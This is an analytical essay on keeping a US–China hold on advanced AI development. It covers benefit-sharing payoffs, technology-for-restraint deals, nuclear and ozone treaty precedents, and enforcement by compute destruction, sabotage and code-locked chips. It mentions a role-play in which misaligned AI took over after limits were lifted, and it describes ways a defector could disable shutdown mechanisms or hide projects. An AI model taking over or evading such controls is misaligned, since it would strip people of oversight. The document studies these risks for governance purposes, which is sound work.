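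A promise to share the winner's gains lowers the breakout payoff (T), because the winner has to give away part of the gains, and raises the exposure payoff (S), because the party left behind gets a share.

### How large would the share have to be?

In Gan's main example, a mutual hold is worth 2.5 to each country, a lone breakout 3.2, a race 1.0, and holding while the rival breaks out 0.6. Sole control of advanced AI is worth 4, and the world survives a lone breakout 80% of the time, so the prize is worth 3.2 on average. (The breakout payoff is also 3.2 because the value of survival and the cost of development happen to cancel.)

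Suppose the winner can hand over any part of this prize and gives its rival a share *s*. The payoffs become

T = 3.2 − 3.2*s* and S = 0.6 + 3.2*s*.

If both race, we assume that the amounts they would owe each other cancel, so the race payoff stays at 1.0. We added these transfers to Gan's model, and the results are arithmetic on illustrative numbers, not estimates.

| Share handed over | Breaking out alone | Holding while the rival breaks out | Result |
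|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.20 | 0.60 | Breakout pays if the chance of timely discovery is below 32% |
| 10% | 2.88 | 0.92 | Breakout pays if the chance of timely discovery is below 20% |
| 15% | 2.72 | 1.08 | Breakout pays, and the rival would rather wait than race |
| 25% | 2.40 | 1.40 | Holding is better whatever the rival does |

A party does better by waiting than by racing once the share exceeds 12.5%. At about 22%, it no longer does better by breaking out than by keeping the mutual hold, and above that level the parties would not need monitoring to deter each other.

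A promised share between 12.5% and 22% can make a hold less stable. A party that discovers a breakout would rather wait for its share than restart its own development, so the other party is still tempted to break out but no longer faces retaliation. A moderately generous promise could be worse for the hold than a small one. The result might still be safer than a race, since in this example a catastrophe is half as likely if only one country advances.

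All of this assumes that the winner shares what it promised. A party that plans to keep everything still expects 3.2 from breaking out, however much it has promised. If the other party sees only a 50% chance that the winner will keep its promise, the promised share must exceed 25% before that party prefers waiting to racing.

### Why the winner might not pay

Promises to share the benefits run into the commitment problem again, because a winner with a decisive strategic advantage could keep everything and nobody could punish it. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, a post on how the United States could use benefit-sharing, lists ordinary ways to make promises credible, including a record of keeping them, inspections, treaties and agreed penalties. It warns that these may stop working late in AI development, when the leader could break almost any commitment with few consequences. Rivals might then refuse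 even a deal whose terms they liked, and they might refuse even if they were wrong about how powerful the leader was.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine a related promise, that the United States would not use such an advantage to threaten other countries' survival. One difficulty they describe is that a penalty that looks large today may be trivial to a country that AI has made much richer and stronger. Another is that a country's intentions can change, either because new leaders take over or because power changes the existing ones. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the United States gained from it. Finke adds that a good reputation is especially valuable if states with advanced AI still gain from trading with those that lack it, though it is uncertain whether they would.

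The promise may not have to be completely reliable, though. Patell and Guest point out that rivals may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, or expect it to be temporary. The promise then has to reassure them only until the balance changes. A loser whose nuclear forces survived could also still press the winner to keep the promise.

Rapid growth would also make payments easier to afford. A country whose economy had grown tenfold could give away a quarter of its output and still have 7.5 times as much as before. But being able to afford this would not by itself give the country a reason to do it.

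### Can the parties make the promise safer?

If the payment comes in advance, nobody has to trust the winner to share the benefits later, but the payer has to trust the recipient not to take the money and race. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, conclude that a lump sum does not work between states unless some authority can enforce the contract.

With instalments, each side risks only one payment at a time. But in Stafford and Trager's model, where the leader keeps advancing and pays the laggard to stop, the arrangement can fail. The further ahead the leader gets, the less it fears a race and the less it will pay. The laggard expects the payments to end, so it plans to resume racing just before they do. The leader expects that, so it plans to stop paying even earlier. The same reasoning applies to each earlier payment, back to the first, so they never make the deal. Instalments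 can still work if discoveries are rare, because the payments then last long enough to be worth waiting for.

A mutual hold avoids part of this difficulty because the leader is not moving ahead. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests small, reversible steps. For example, China could halt its AI programme without dismantling it, so it could restart if the United States broke the agreement. This would give the United States a reason to keep paying, but it would also leave China able to break the hold.

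Under cross-ownership, each side would own part of the other's AI companies and receive part of their profits automatically. This could work between companies that answer to the same courts, and Amazon and Google already own large stakes in Anthropic. It is much weaker between states, because a government can freeze foreign assets on its territory. Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

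A leader could also compensate others with access to its models. *Sharing the AI Windfall* describes many ways to limit that access. The leader could offer models built for narrow purposes, or general ones that are one to three generations old. It could monitor how the recipient uses the models, slow them down, or keep the power to cut off access. These limits protect the leader, but the recipient could lose all its access once the leader had won. If the leader handed over the model itself, it could not take the model back, but the recipient could use the model in its own programme.

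#### A legal pledge by companies

*The Windfall Clause* (Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, 2019) proposes that companies make a binding pledge, before anyone knows who will win, to donate a significant part of any extremely large profits for the broad benefit of humanity. It defines these as profits a company could not earn without economically transformative breakthroughs in AI. The pledge costs little at first, since such profits may never come.

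A pledge of this kind could discourage breakout even if rivals received little of the money. Suppose the whole prize in the earlier example is profit and the winner gives half of it away, divided equally among everyone on Earth. China has about 17% of the world's population, so it would receive about 8.5% of the prize, too little to make it prefer waiting to racing. But a lone breakout would now be worth only 1.6 to the company's side, well below the 2.5 from a mutual hold. If both sides made similar pledges, each would face a trust dilemma and would do better to hold if it thought there was more than about a one in eight chance that the other would hold too.

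A court could enforce the pledge against a company more easily than against a government. A state could cancel the pledge by law, take over the company, or use its AI for military purposes that produce no profit to share.

### Trading technology for restraint

Stafford and Trager propose giving the lagging state knowledge instead of money. In their model, two states choose in each round whether to do research. Research sometimes yields a discovery and sometimes causes an accident that harms both states. Each discovery brings some immediate benefit and may be the one that produces transformative AI. The first state to develop it gains a lasting benefit, and the other suffers a lasting loss.

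The two states can avoid a race if the laggard stops its research and the leader hands over one older discovery each time it makes a new one, which keeps the distance between them the same. If either side breaks the deal, they go back to racing. Under the deal, the leader is sure to arrive first, and the laggard gets a steady supply of tested technology without paying for research. Accidents also become less frequent because only one state is experimenting.

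The deal can last where one based on money would fail, because the laggard never falls further behind and so can always threaten to resume racing. It also partly avoids the objection that the winner might refuse to pay. The laggard receives knowledge before the race is over, and nobody can take that knowledge back, though the leader does not share the final discovery.

#### Why the gap has to be the right size

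Stafford and Trager find that the deal sometimes works only if the gap between the leader and the laggard is neither too small nor too large, which they call the Goldilocks effect. In one numerical example, both states keep the deal when the leader is two discoveries ahead. If the leader is only one ahead, the laggard has a good enough chance of overtaking that it prefers to race. If the leader is three or more ahead, the laggard is not enough of a threat to make the leader keep sharing.

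The deal may need high stakes to work. In that example, the laggard loses 4 in every later round if it loses the race. If this loss were only 1, the laggard would accept the deal at any distance, but the leader would always refuse because it would no longer have enough to lose from a race.

The effect appears when the immediate benefits of research are moderate. If they are small, a laggard that is far enough behind either drops out or accepts the deal, so no gap is too large to avoid a race. If they are very large, both states race however far apart they are.

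Stafford and Trager find that sharing older discoveries can, in some cases, deter a laggard from researching in secret even when the leader cannot check. An honest laggard gets those discoveries free, while one that researches in secret has to pay for the work and may cause an accident that exposes it. They also find cases in which the laggard would still gain from secret research, and in those cases the leader never agrees to share.

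This deal differs from a capability hold because only the laggard stops. The leader continues to transformative AI, and it could use its secure position to proceed more carefully, but the deal doesn't require it to. In a mutual hold, the leader would make no new discoveries, so each older discovery it gave the laggard would shrink the gap. In the numerical example, a single transfer would cut the gap from two discoveries to one, and the laggard would then prefer to race.

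### How shared technology brings breakout closer

Gan's equations show that a smaller capability gap between the two countries could shorten the hold. If shared technology halved the gap at the start of the hold, the follower's catch-up time would fall from 12 months to about 8.5, and the hold in his main example could last only until about month 6 instead of month 18.9. If sharing closed two-thirds of the gap, the hold could not begin at the same cost of monitoring.

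Safety knowledge is better to share, because in Gan's model it reduces danger without speeding up capability research. In one version, the follower's project stays dangerous after the leader has finished its own. If the leader pauses for 12 months and the follower learns nothing from the leader's safety work, the chance of catastrophe is 94%. It falls to 47% if the follower adopts half of the leader's safety progress. In practice, safety knowledge is harder to separate from capability research, since some methods for making a model do what people intend also make it more useful.

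Plan A accepts the risk of sharing capability. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, says in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that other companies and countries should be able to catch up with the leaders. He considers it terrible for a few companies or governments to have a monopoly on advanced AI. Countries with similar AI have less reason to fear one another's existing systems, but each also has less time to respond if another breaks out.

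### What happened when states traded benefits for restraint

#### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is Stafford and Trager's main example. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology to countries without it. Many of those countries objected to a permanent division between nuclear powers and everyone else. The objectors included several countries that American intelligence had judged capable of building a bomb within a decade. In response, the superpowers added a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise to share it.

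Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, although about 40 have the capability to develop them. It is hard to say how much of this restraint the bargain caused, because many countries also relied on an ally's nuclear weapons for protection. Stafford and Trager cite a historian, Dane Swango, who denies that the United States saw the treaty as a trade of assistance for restraint. They reply that the countries giving up the weapons insisted on getting something in return.

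Civilian nuclear help could also make it easier to build a bomb. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear explosion, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Some studies find that countries receiving civilian assistance are more likely to seek nuclear weapons, though one of them also finds that treaty members are less likely to start a weapons programme. After the Indian explosion, most major suppliers required recipients to join non-proliferation agreements. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* describes a continuing debate over whether the system has done more harm than good.

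#### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. China and India stayed out at first. In 1990, the members agreed to create a fund through which richer countries would cover the extra cost of switching to substitutes. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since spent about $4 billion, every country has joined the treaty, and the world has phased out nearly 99% of the chemicals it covers.

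The fund paid for compliance project by project, and the treaty acknowledged that developing countries' ability to comply would depend on the money and technology they received. If rich countries stopped paying, they would set back the phase-out and harm themselves too. Members also restricted trade in the chemicals with outsiders, so a country that refused to join lost some of that trade as well as the money.

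Some producers still cheated. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of a banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for several years, and later research traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell. The offenders saved money on making foam but gained no power over other countries, so those countries had time to find the source and press for it to end. A party that broke an AI hold might gain far more than a cheaper product, and no fund could compensate it for giving up that gain as easily as it could pay for new factory equipment.

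#### The Agreed Framework with North Korea

In October 1994, North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme. In return, an American-led consortium would supply 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year and build two power reactors less suitable for making bombs by a target date of 2003. International inspectors monitored the freeze, and North Korea made no new plutonium at its main site for eight years.

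The benefits arrived slowly. Many in Congress disliked the deal, oil deliveries were often late, and the consortium did not pour the first concrete for the reactors until August 2002. Two months later, the United States accused North Korea of running a secret programme to enrich uranium, another route to a bomb. The consortium then stopped delivering oil. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003, and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

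The instalments restrained North Korea for eight years at the site that inspectors could see, but they did not stop secret work elsewhere. North Korea had also kept its reactor and its spent fuel, so it could resume quickly. The most valuable benefit, the two promised reactors, was due at the end, so North Korea had good reason to doubt that it would ever arrive.

### Who would receive the benefits of AI?

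Recent proposals for sharing AI are mostly aimed at countries that could not break out alone. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis et al., 2025) defines benefit-sharing as efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's economic and social benefits. It lists several motives, including growth in poorer countries and greater technological independence. One geopolitical motive is closer to a side payment, since leading states could make access conditional on common safety rules.

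*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) considers offering AI resources and technology to attract countries not at the forefront of development. It also describes joint international laboratories and a certification scheme in which member states would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, published by an Oxford University research group, combines redistribution and technology transfer with limits on the spread of dangerous capabilities.

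In July 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed an international forum for AI, partly to spread the benefits beyond a handful of companies. He cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as one model, but SiliconANGLE (2026) calls enforcement the open question. Plan A also covers sharing within countries. In its scenario, only 8% of Americans still have paid work by 2036–37, and the gains from AI pay for a citizens' dividend. That could ease domestic pressure to end the hold, because voters would already be living on what existing AI produced.

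Countries outside the race could help a hold last, for example by refusing to host secret data centres. *Sharing the AI Windfall* also suggests offering protection and money to Taiwan in return for help controlling the chip supply. But a poor country may be unable to use what it receives. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of AI Benefit Sharing* notes that few countries are ready to adopt the most advanced systems, and that people disagree about what counts as a benefit or as sharing.

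None of this gives the United States or China much reason to keep a hold. *Sharing the AI Windfall* argues that the United States might have to share power to persuade China to give up its most advanced AI work, for instance by giving China a say in how the strongest American models are used. Even then, China may not think it needs a deal. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, points out that China already leads the United States in batteries, electricity and industrial robots, and may not expect a months-long lag in AI to be fatal. The AI Futures Project agreed that this would weaken China's reason for a deal, but replied that it would strengthen America's, since the side falling behind generally has more to gain.

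### What money cannot replace

Governments want some things from AI that a winner cannot easily share, such as military security, independence and the status of leading the field. In the earlier example, the winner could share the whole prize. If it could share only half, the two thresholds would double, to 25% and about 44% of the shareable part. If less than about 22% of the prize could be shared, even giving all of it away would not make a lone breakout less attractive than a mutual hold.

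A promise of security is also harder to enforce than a promise of money. In 1994, Ukraine agreed to give up the nuclear weapons it had inherited from the Soviet Union. In return, it got a promise of fuel for its power stations and assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain that they would respect its borders. The fuel arrived, but Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022.

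A country offered useful technology may still care about its status. India has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it considers discriminatory because it lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to everyone else. China could object in the same way to an AI agreement that offered it benefits for remaining second, particularly if Friedman is right about how much the Communist Party values self-reliance. China would give up less under a mutual hold, because the United States would have to stop too.

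## What else could make breaking a hold unprofitable?

Benefit-sharing depends on the winner keeping its promise after winning. Other measures act earlier, by preventing a party that breaks a hold from getting far enough ahead to win.

Inspection raises the chance that rivals discover a breakout in time. Denial lowers the chance that a breakout would succeed even if nobody discovered it. In the earlier repeated-game example, a party keeps to the hold as long as its chance of winning outright is below about 19%. If timely discovery always stops a breakout, inspectors then have to be this good:

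| Chance that an undiscovered breakout wins | Chance of timely discovery needed |
|---|---|
| 80% | 77% |
| 40% | 53% |
| 25% | 26% |
| Below 19% | None |

On this reasoning, the most stable agreement is the one whose first defector gains the least chance of winning, which may not be the one with the best inspectors. Suppose inspectors would catch 70% of breakouts in time, but the rest would win 80% of the time. A defector then has a 24% chance of winning and breaks the hold. If inspectors would catch only 40%, but the rest would win 25% of the time, the chance is 15% and the hold survives.

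### How Plan A would work

The fullest design of this kind is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as a recommendation rather than a forecast. The plan begins with chips. According to *Introducing Plan A*, the United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate all existing ones, and move them into data centres that both sides audit. The plan's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, discusses it in the 80,000 Hours episode *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, whose summary estimates that the initial monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion and that the later cost would be perhaps 0.1–1% of each new data centre.

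Companies would also have to publish their research, including live logs of activity in their research data centres, although customers' conversations would stay private. Kokotajlo prefers this to government auditors because a company that expects an auditor once a month could break the rules between visits. Public logs would also let rival companies, which have a strong incentive to report violations, check the work. This addresses suspicion but brings the trailing country closer to the leader.

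AI would advance slowly until it matched top human experts in 2035, and development would then pause until 2040, or longer if alignment remained unsolved. Before the pause, the monitored projects could move just fast enough to stay ahead of any hidden one, so cheating would bring no advantage even if it went undetected. That protection would weaken once the pause began.

Kokotajlo argues that people who fear hidden projects should fear an open race more. If a project with about 1% of the world's compute could reach superintelligence in two years, the leading companies could probably do it in a few months. This is a good argument for preferring Plan A to a race.

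A cheat might also benefit even if it doesn't win. The scenario gives a hidden Chinese project less than a 10% chance of success and concludes that it would not be worth trying. A reader commenting on a post by the AI Futures Project objects that slowing America could be a goal in itself. NIPP (2026), which is sceptical of AI arms control, likewise argues that China benefits from slowing everyone else while it tries to speed up. Preventing a cheat from winning would not remove this incentive. The incentive would be weaker if, as Kokotajlo believes, much of China's progress comes from copying American work, because slowing America would then slow China too.

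### Data centres on a rival's doorstep

Plan A lets companies keep adding chips, so a breakout would go faster the longer the deal lasted. To counter this, each side would be able to destroy the data centres that the other had built since the deal began. Plan A calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

Kokotajlo proposes that America build its new data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and that China build its own in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each country would move to seize the other's sites, and the staff there would presumably destroy the chips to keep them from the enemy. Kokotajlo thinks these seizures would be less likely to start a world war than Chinese missiles landing near Washington. The host countries would get money, jobs and perhaps a share of the data centres, and he would accept other hosts if Mongolia and Canada refused.

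The arrangement reduces what a defector could gain from breaking the hold. The defector would lose most of its compute, and both sides would return to roughly the amounts they had before the deal. But this works only if the other side notices the breach, acts quickly and is willing to lose its own new data centres in return.

Tom Davidson of Forethought doubts all three. If the explosion in AI capability took only days or weeks, a delay of a few days could be fatal. A defector could send troops to guard its data centres or secretly disable the shutdown mechanism, then copy its models and algorithms elsewhere before the attack. If a third power such as Europe were involved, some sites would be out of America's reach, and America would have to trust China to destroy them.

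Davidson's most serious doubt is whether a country would be willing to carry out the threat. The fear of retaliation that stops a country from attacking in a nuclear stand-off could here stop it from punishing a defector. The damage would also go well beyond data centres, because a defector with intact chip factories and robots could soon rebuild. Plan A therefore leaves those open to attack by the rival too, and Davidson estimates that carrying out the threat would destroy most of the physical economy.

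Suppose a country would lose 20% of all it values by destroying everything, and 100% if a rival's breakout succeeded. It should carry out the threat only if it thinks the breakout is more than 20% likely to succeed. If AI came to do most of the country's work and the loss from destroying everything rose to 60%, that threshold would also rise to 60%. The threat would therefore become less credible as the economy came to depend on AI, which is also when a breakout would be fastest.

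China would have another reason to hesitate before breaking the hold. Under Plan A, America would have less than twice as much compute as China in 2040. Each country would also keep some chips in storage, safe from attack, in proportion to what it had before the deal. If the two sides destroyed all the other chips, America would have ten times as much compute as China. The threat of that destruction would therefore deter America less than China from breaking out.

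Kokotajlo accepts that the cost would be huge and wants it to be, so that nobody uses the threat in a dispute over tariffs. He also accepts that America might call the other countries' bluff and build superintelligence. He argues that in that case those countries must have judged the danger fairly small, and the world would still have had several more years to prepare. But this argument relies on those countries having judged correctly, and he says his greatest concern is that regulators will approve something dangerous.

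One fix Davidson suggests is to let highly reliable AI systems destroy the data centres without human approval. This would remove the hesitation but make false alarms disastrous. If two countries checked each other every month for five years, the chance of a false alarm on each check would have to be no more than about one in 2,300 to keep the overall risk below 5%. Friedman sees a similar danger even with humans in charge. Data centres are exposed, unlike nuclear submarines, which can survive a first strike, so a worried government would be tempted to strike or seize the other side's before it lost its own.

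Plan A also says little about disputes too small to justify destruction. In its example, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning on the job, American regulators want it banned, and the two presidents bargain and threaten until they agree. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that agreements normally exist to replace this kind of bargaining with rules. It adds that a government might use the threat of destruction for other purposes, for example if its economy depended less on AI than its rival's. A Plan A author replied that the team would gladly adopt a better procedure, and that even the loose arrangement is better than none.

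### How likely is Plan A to last?

The earlier figure of 48% for the chance of collapse or serious impairment within ten years comes from Friedman's account of the AI Futures Project's analysis. Other statements from the team are consistent with it. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, calls a breakdown of the deal a bigger and more underrated risk than hidden projects.

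Countries also have to adopt the deal in the first place. The 80,000 Hours summary reports that the authors give something like Plan A a 5–20% chance of happening, while Friedman reports 3–15%. Combining the higher range with the 48% gives roughly a 3–10% chance that the countries adopt the deal and keep it in good order for ten years. Even with Plan A, Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15%.

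The AI Futures Project has run about ten role-playing exercises in which the United States and China start out wanting such a deal. According to Kokotajlo, they went much better on average than exercises without one, but some failed. In one, the countries limited compute without publishing research and learned little about alignment. A new American administration then lifted the limits, and misaligned AI took over. He recalls about two failures of this sort. The players know the plan's authors, so their choices are poor evidence of what governments would do. But this failure came from a change of leadership, which inspections can't prevent.

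Friedman also reports that the project's own assessment rates core verification work as not started or not on track. He would begin with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either side could reverse. Kokotajlo has moved partly in this direction. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then ask China to match it. He suggests requiring companies to use 80% of their compute to serve customers and 20% for research and training, which he guesses would slow progress by 25–50%. This would ease pressure from investors, since companies would have more to sell, but it would barely reduce the reward for winning.

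### Deterrence by sabotage

Plan A makes data centres vulnerable by agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that they are already vulnerable without one. Any state that makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by methods ranging from secretly degrading a training run to bombing a data centre. They call this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state that expected its project to be sabotaged before it succeeded would have little reason to start.

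Rivals need a clear sign that it is time to act. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that radar can detect a missile launch and that both sides know this, whereas experts would probably disagree about whether an AI project had become dangerous. The paper makes this criticism of Plan A, but it applies even more to MAIM, which has no agreed limits. A hold would help, because a training run above a fixed size is easier to recognise than a bid for dominance, but small-scale research on algorithms would still give no clear signal.

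The attack also has to succeed before the project finishes. If a project needs six months and a rival has a 30% chance of stopping it each month, the project has a 12% chance of finishing. If AI shortened the work to one month, that chance would rise to 70%. Sabotage might also destroy the chips but not what researchers had learned, or miss a copy of the model stored elsewhere.

Finally, each side has to believe that sabotage will not lead to a wider war. *To MAIM or not to MAIM*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls the framework unrealistic and argues that the AI race increases the incentive to strike a competitor's infrastructure first. It recommends making AI systems harder to attack. That would discourage reckless attacks but also protect a state that had broken a hold.

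Sabotage is more useful as a last resort against a visible breach than as a substitute for an agreement. It reduces the gain from breaking a hold but adds to suspicion, since a government that fears an attack has reason to hide its projects. Domestic pressure to break the hold could also grow, because voters would be unlikely to support restraint after their country's data centres had been bombed. In Root's model of US–China rivalry, mutual sabotage is part of the bad equilibrium rather than a way out of it.

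### Chips that enforce the limit

Plan A also includes a method that requires no troops, in which new chips would stop working unless they regularly received a code from the rival country. The rival could sign each code with a secret key, and the chip would check the signature before running for another fixed period.

The time between codes limits how much a defector could do before its chips stopped. If research in 2033 went 25 times as fast, as the AI Futures Project's estimates imply, a defector whose chips needed a new code every week could do up to 25 weeks of research at the original pace after its last code. A daily code would cut this to 25 days. By 2040, at about 600 times the original pace, even a daily code would allow more than a year and a half of progress. Even at lower speeds, the codes would have to become more frequent as compute grew.

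Codes could also make punishment more credible. If the chips needed a new code to keep running and received it only after passing an inspection, they would stop by default, and no president would have to order an attack. But a stalled inspection could then shut down much of an economy, and the other country could retaliate by withholding codes.

Governments may not trust the mechanism. Kokotajlo expects some politicians to fear that hidden flaws would let a rival cheat, so the plan also puts data centres abroad. Existing chips also lack the lock, and someone with enough time and skill might remove it from a new chip.

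Davidson suggests dealing with hidden chips by favouring algorithms that work only at very large scale, and by designing software and hardware together so that the best software runs badly on other hardware. A cheat would then gain little from stealing the latest methods. He also suggests training AI systems everywhere to refuse to look for weaknesses in the verification system.

Hardware limits work best against a government that seizes its own declared data centres and resumes work openly. They are less effective against hidden projects. They could also create new political trouble at home, because an opposition party could say that the president had given a foreign rival the power to switch off the economy.

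Limiting the number of chips would be simpler. *Additional research for Plan A* says a version of the plan based on compute limits would be easier to enforce. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement thinks heavy restrictions on compute alone could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative but prefers his own version, because people can destroy chips but cannot uninvent an algorithm.

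Another commenter there thinks researchers may find an algorithm so efficient that it needs only modest hardware, and favours restricting publication to delay its discovery. Someone replied that if the US and Chinese governments both knew such an algorithm, each could run it in secret. Every measure that relies on large data centres would then fail, and the hold would last only if both governments were afraid to use the algorithm.

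### Agreeing on the response in advance

Milder measures are meant to make punishment more reliable without threatening to destroy anything. The parties could agree beforehand on a staged response like the one described earlier, which might include cutting chip supplies to a suspect that refused inspection. A government that followed the agreed stages would be less likely to appear to be preparing its own breakout.

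In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a breach had a 60% chance of being detected, and detection led to a response only half the time, so the penalty had to exceed 6.7 to deter a breach. If advance agreement raised the chance of a response to 90%, a penalty of 3.7 would be enough. This would make it less tempting to break the hold in the hope that a rival will hesitate, but it would not help against a breakout that wins before anyone responds.

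A matched restart is one possible response to a breach. The complying party resumes development until it catches up with the violator, and then both hold again. This removes the violator's lead without starting an endless race, but it is a weaker deterrent. With the payoffs used earlier (T = 5, C = 3, R = 1 and S = 0) and a discount factor of 0.9, holding throughout is worth 30. A breach followed by a matched restart is worth 29.3 if the violator has to hold for one round while its rival catches up, compared with 14 if the breach leads to an endless race.

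After a false alarm, a matched restart does much less harm than an endless race. The race cuts an innocent party's value from 30 to 10, while a matched restart would cut it only to 27. But the accuser would get 32, more than it gets from an honest hold, so it would have a reason to invent violations. Somebody other than the accuser would therefore have to decide when a restart was justified and how far it could go.

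### The MIRI draft agreement

The 2025 draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute combines a low limit on capability with severe enforcement. It would limit training and research and require members to consolidate AI chips in monitored facilities. Members could use sanctions and, if those failed, sabotage against a dangerous project, even in a country outside the treaty. A member that wanted to withdraw would first have to help the others confirm that it could not build dangerous AI afterwards, so it could not simply give notice and race the way the Soviet Union did in 1961.

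The low limit would do much to make breaking this agreement unprofitable. A party that broke it would start without AI systems able to take over AI research, so it would need longer to gain a decisive lead than one that broke a hold at the level of top human experts. Its rivals would have more time to notice and respond, even with imperfect inspection.

The draft treaty leaves more domestic pressure to break the hold than Plan A does. Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group were "not exactly de-growthers", and Plan A keeps the economy growing very fast. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would give up useful AI and America's technological lead, and impose costs on industry and financial markets. The treaty also depends on governments agreeing with them about the danger. A state that thought superintelligence was safe or far away would see disabling its data centre as an ordinary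 act of war, and might respond accordingly.
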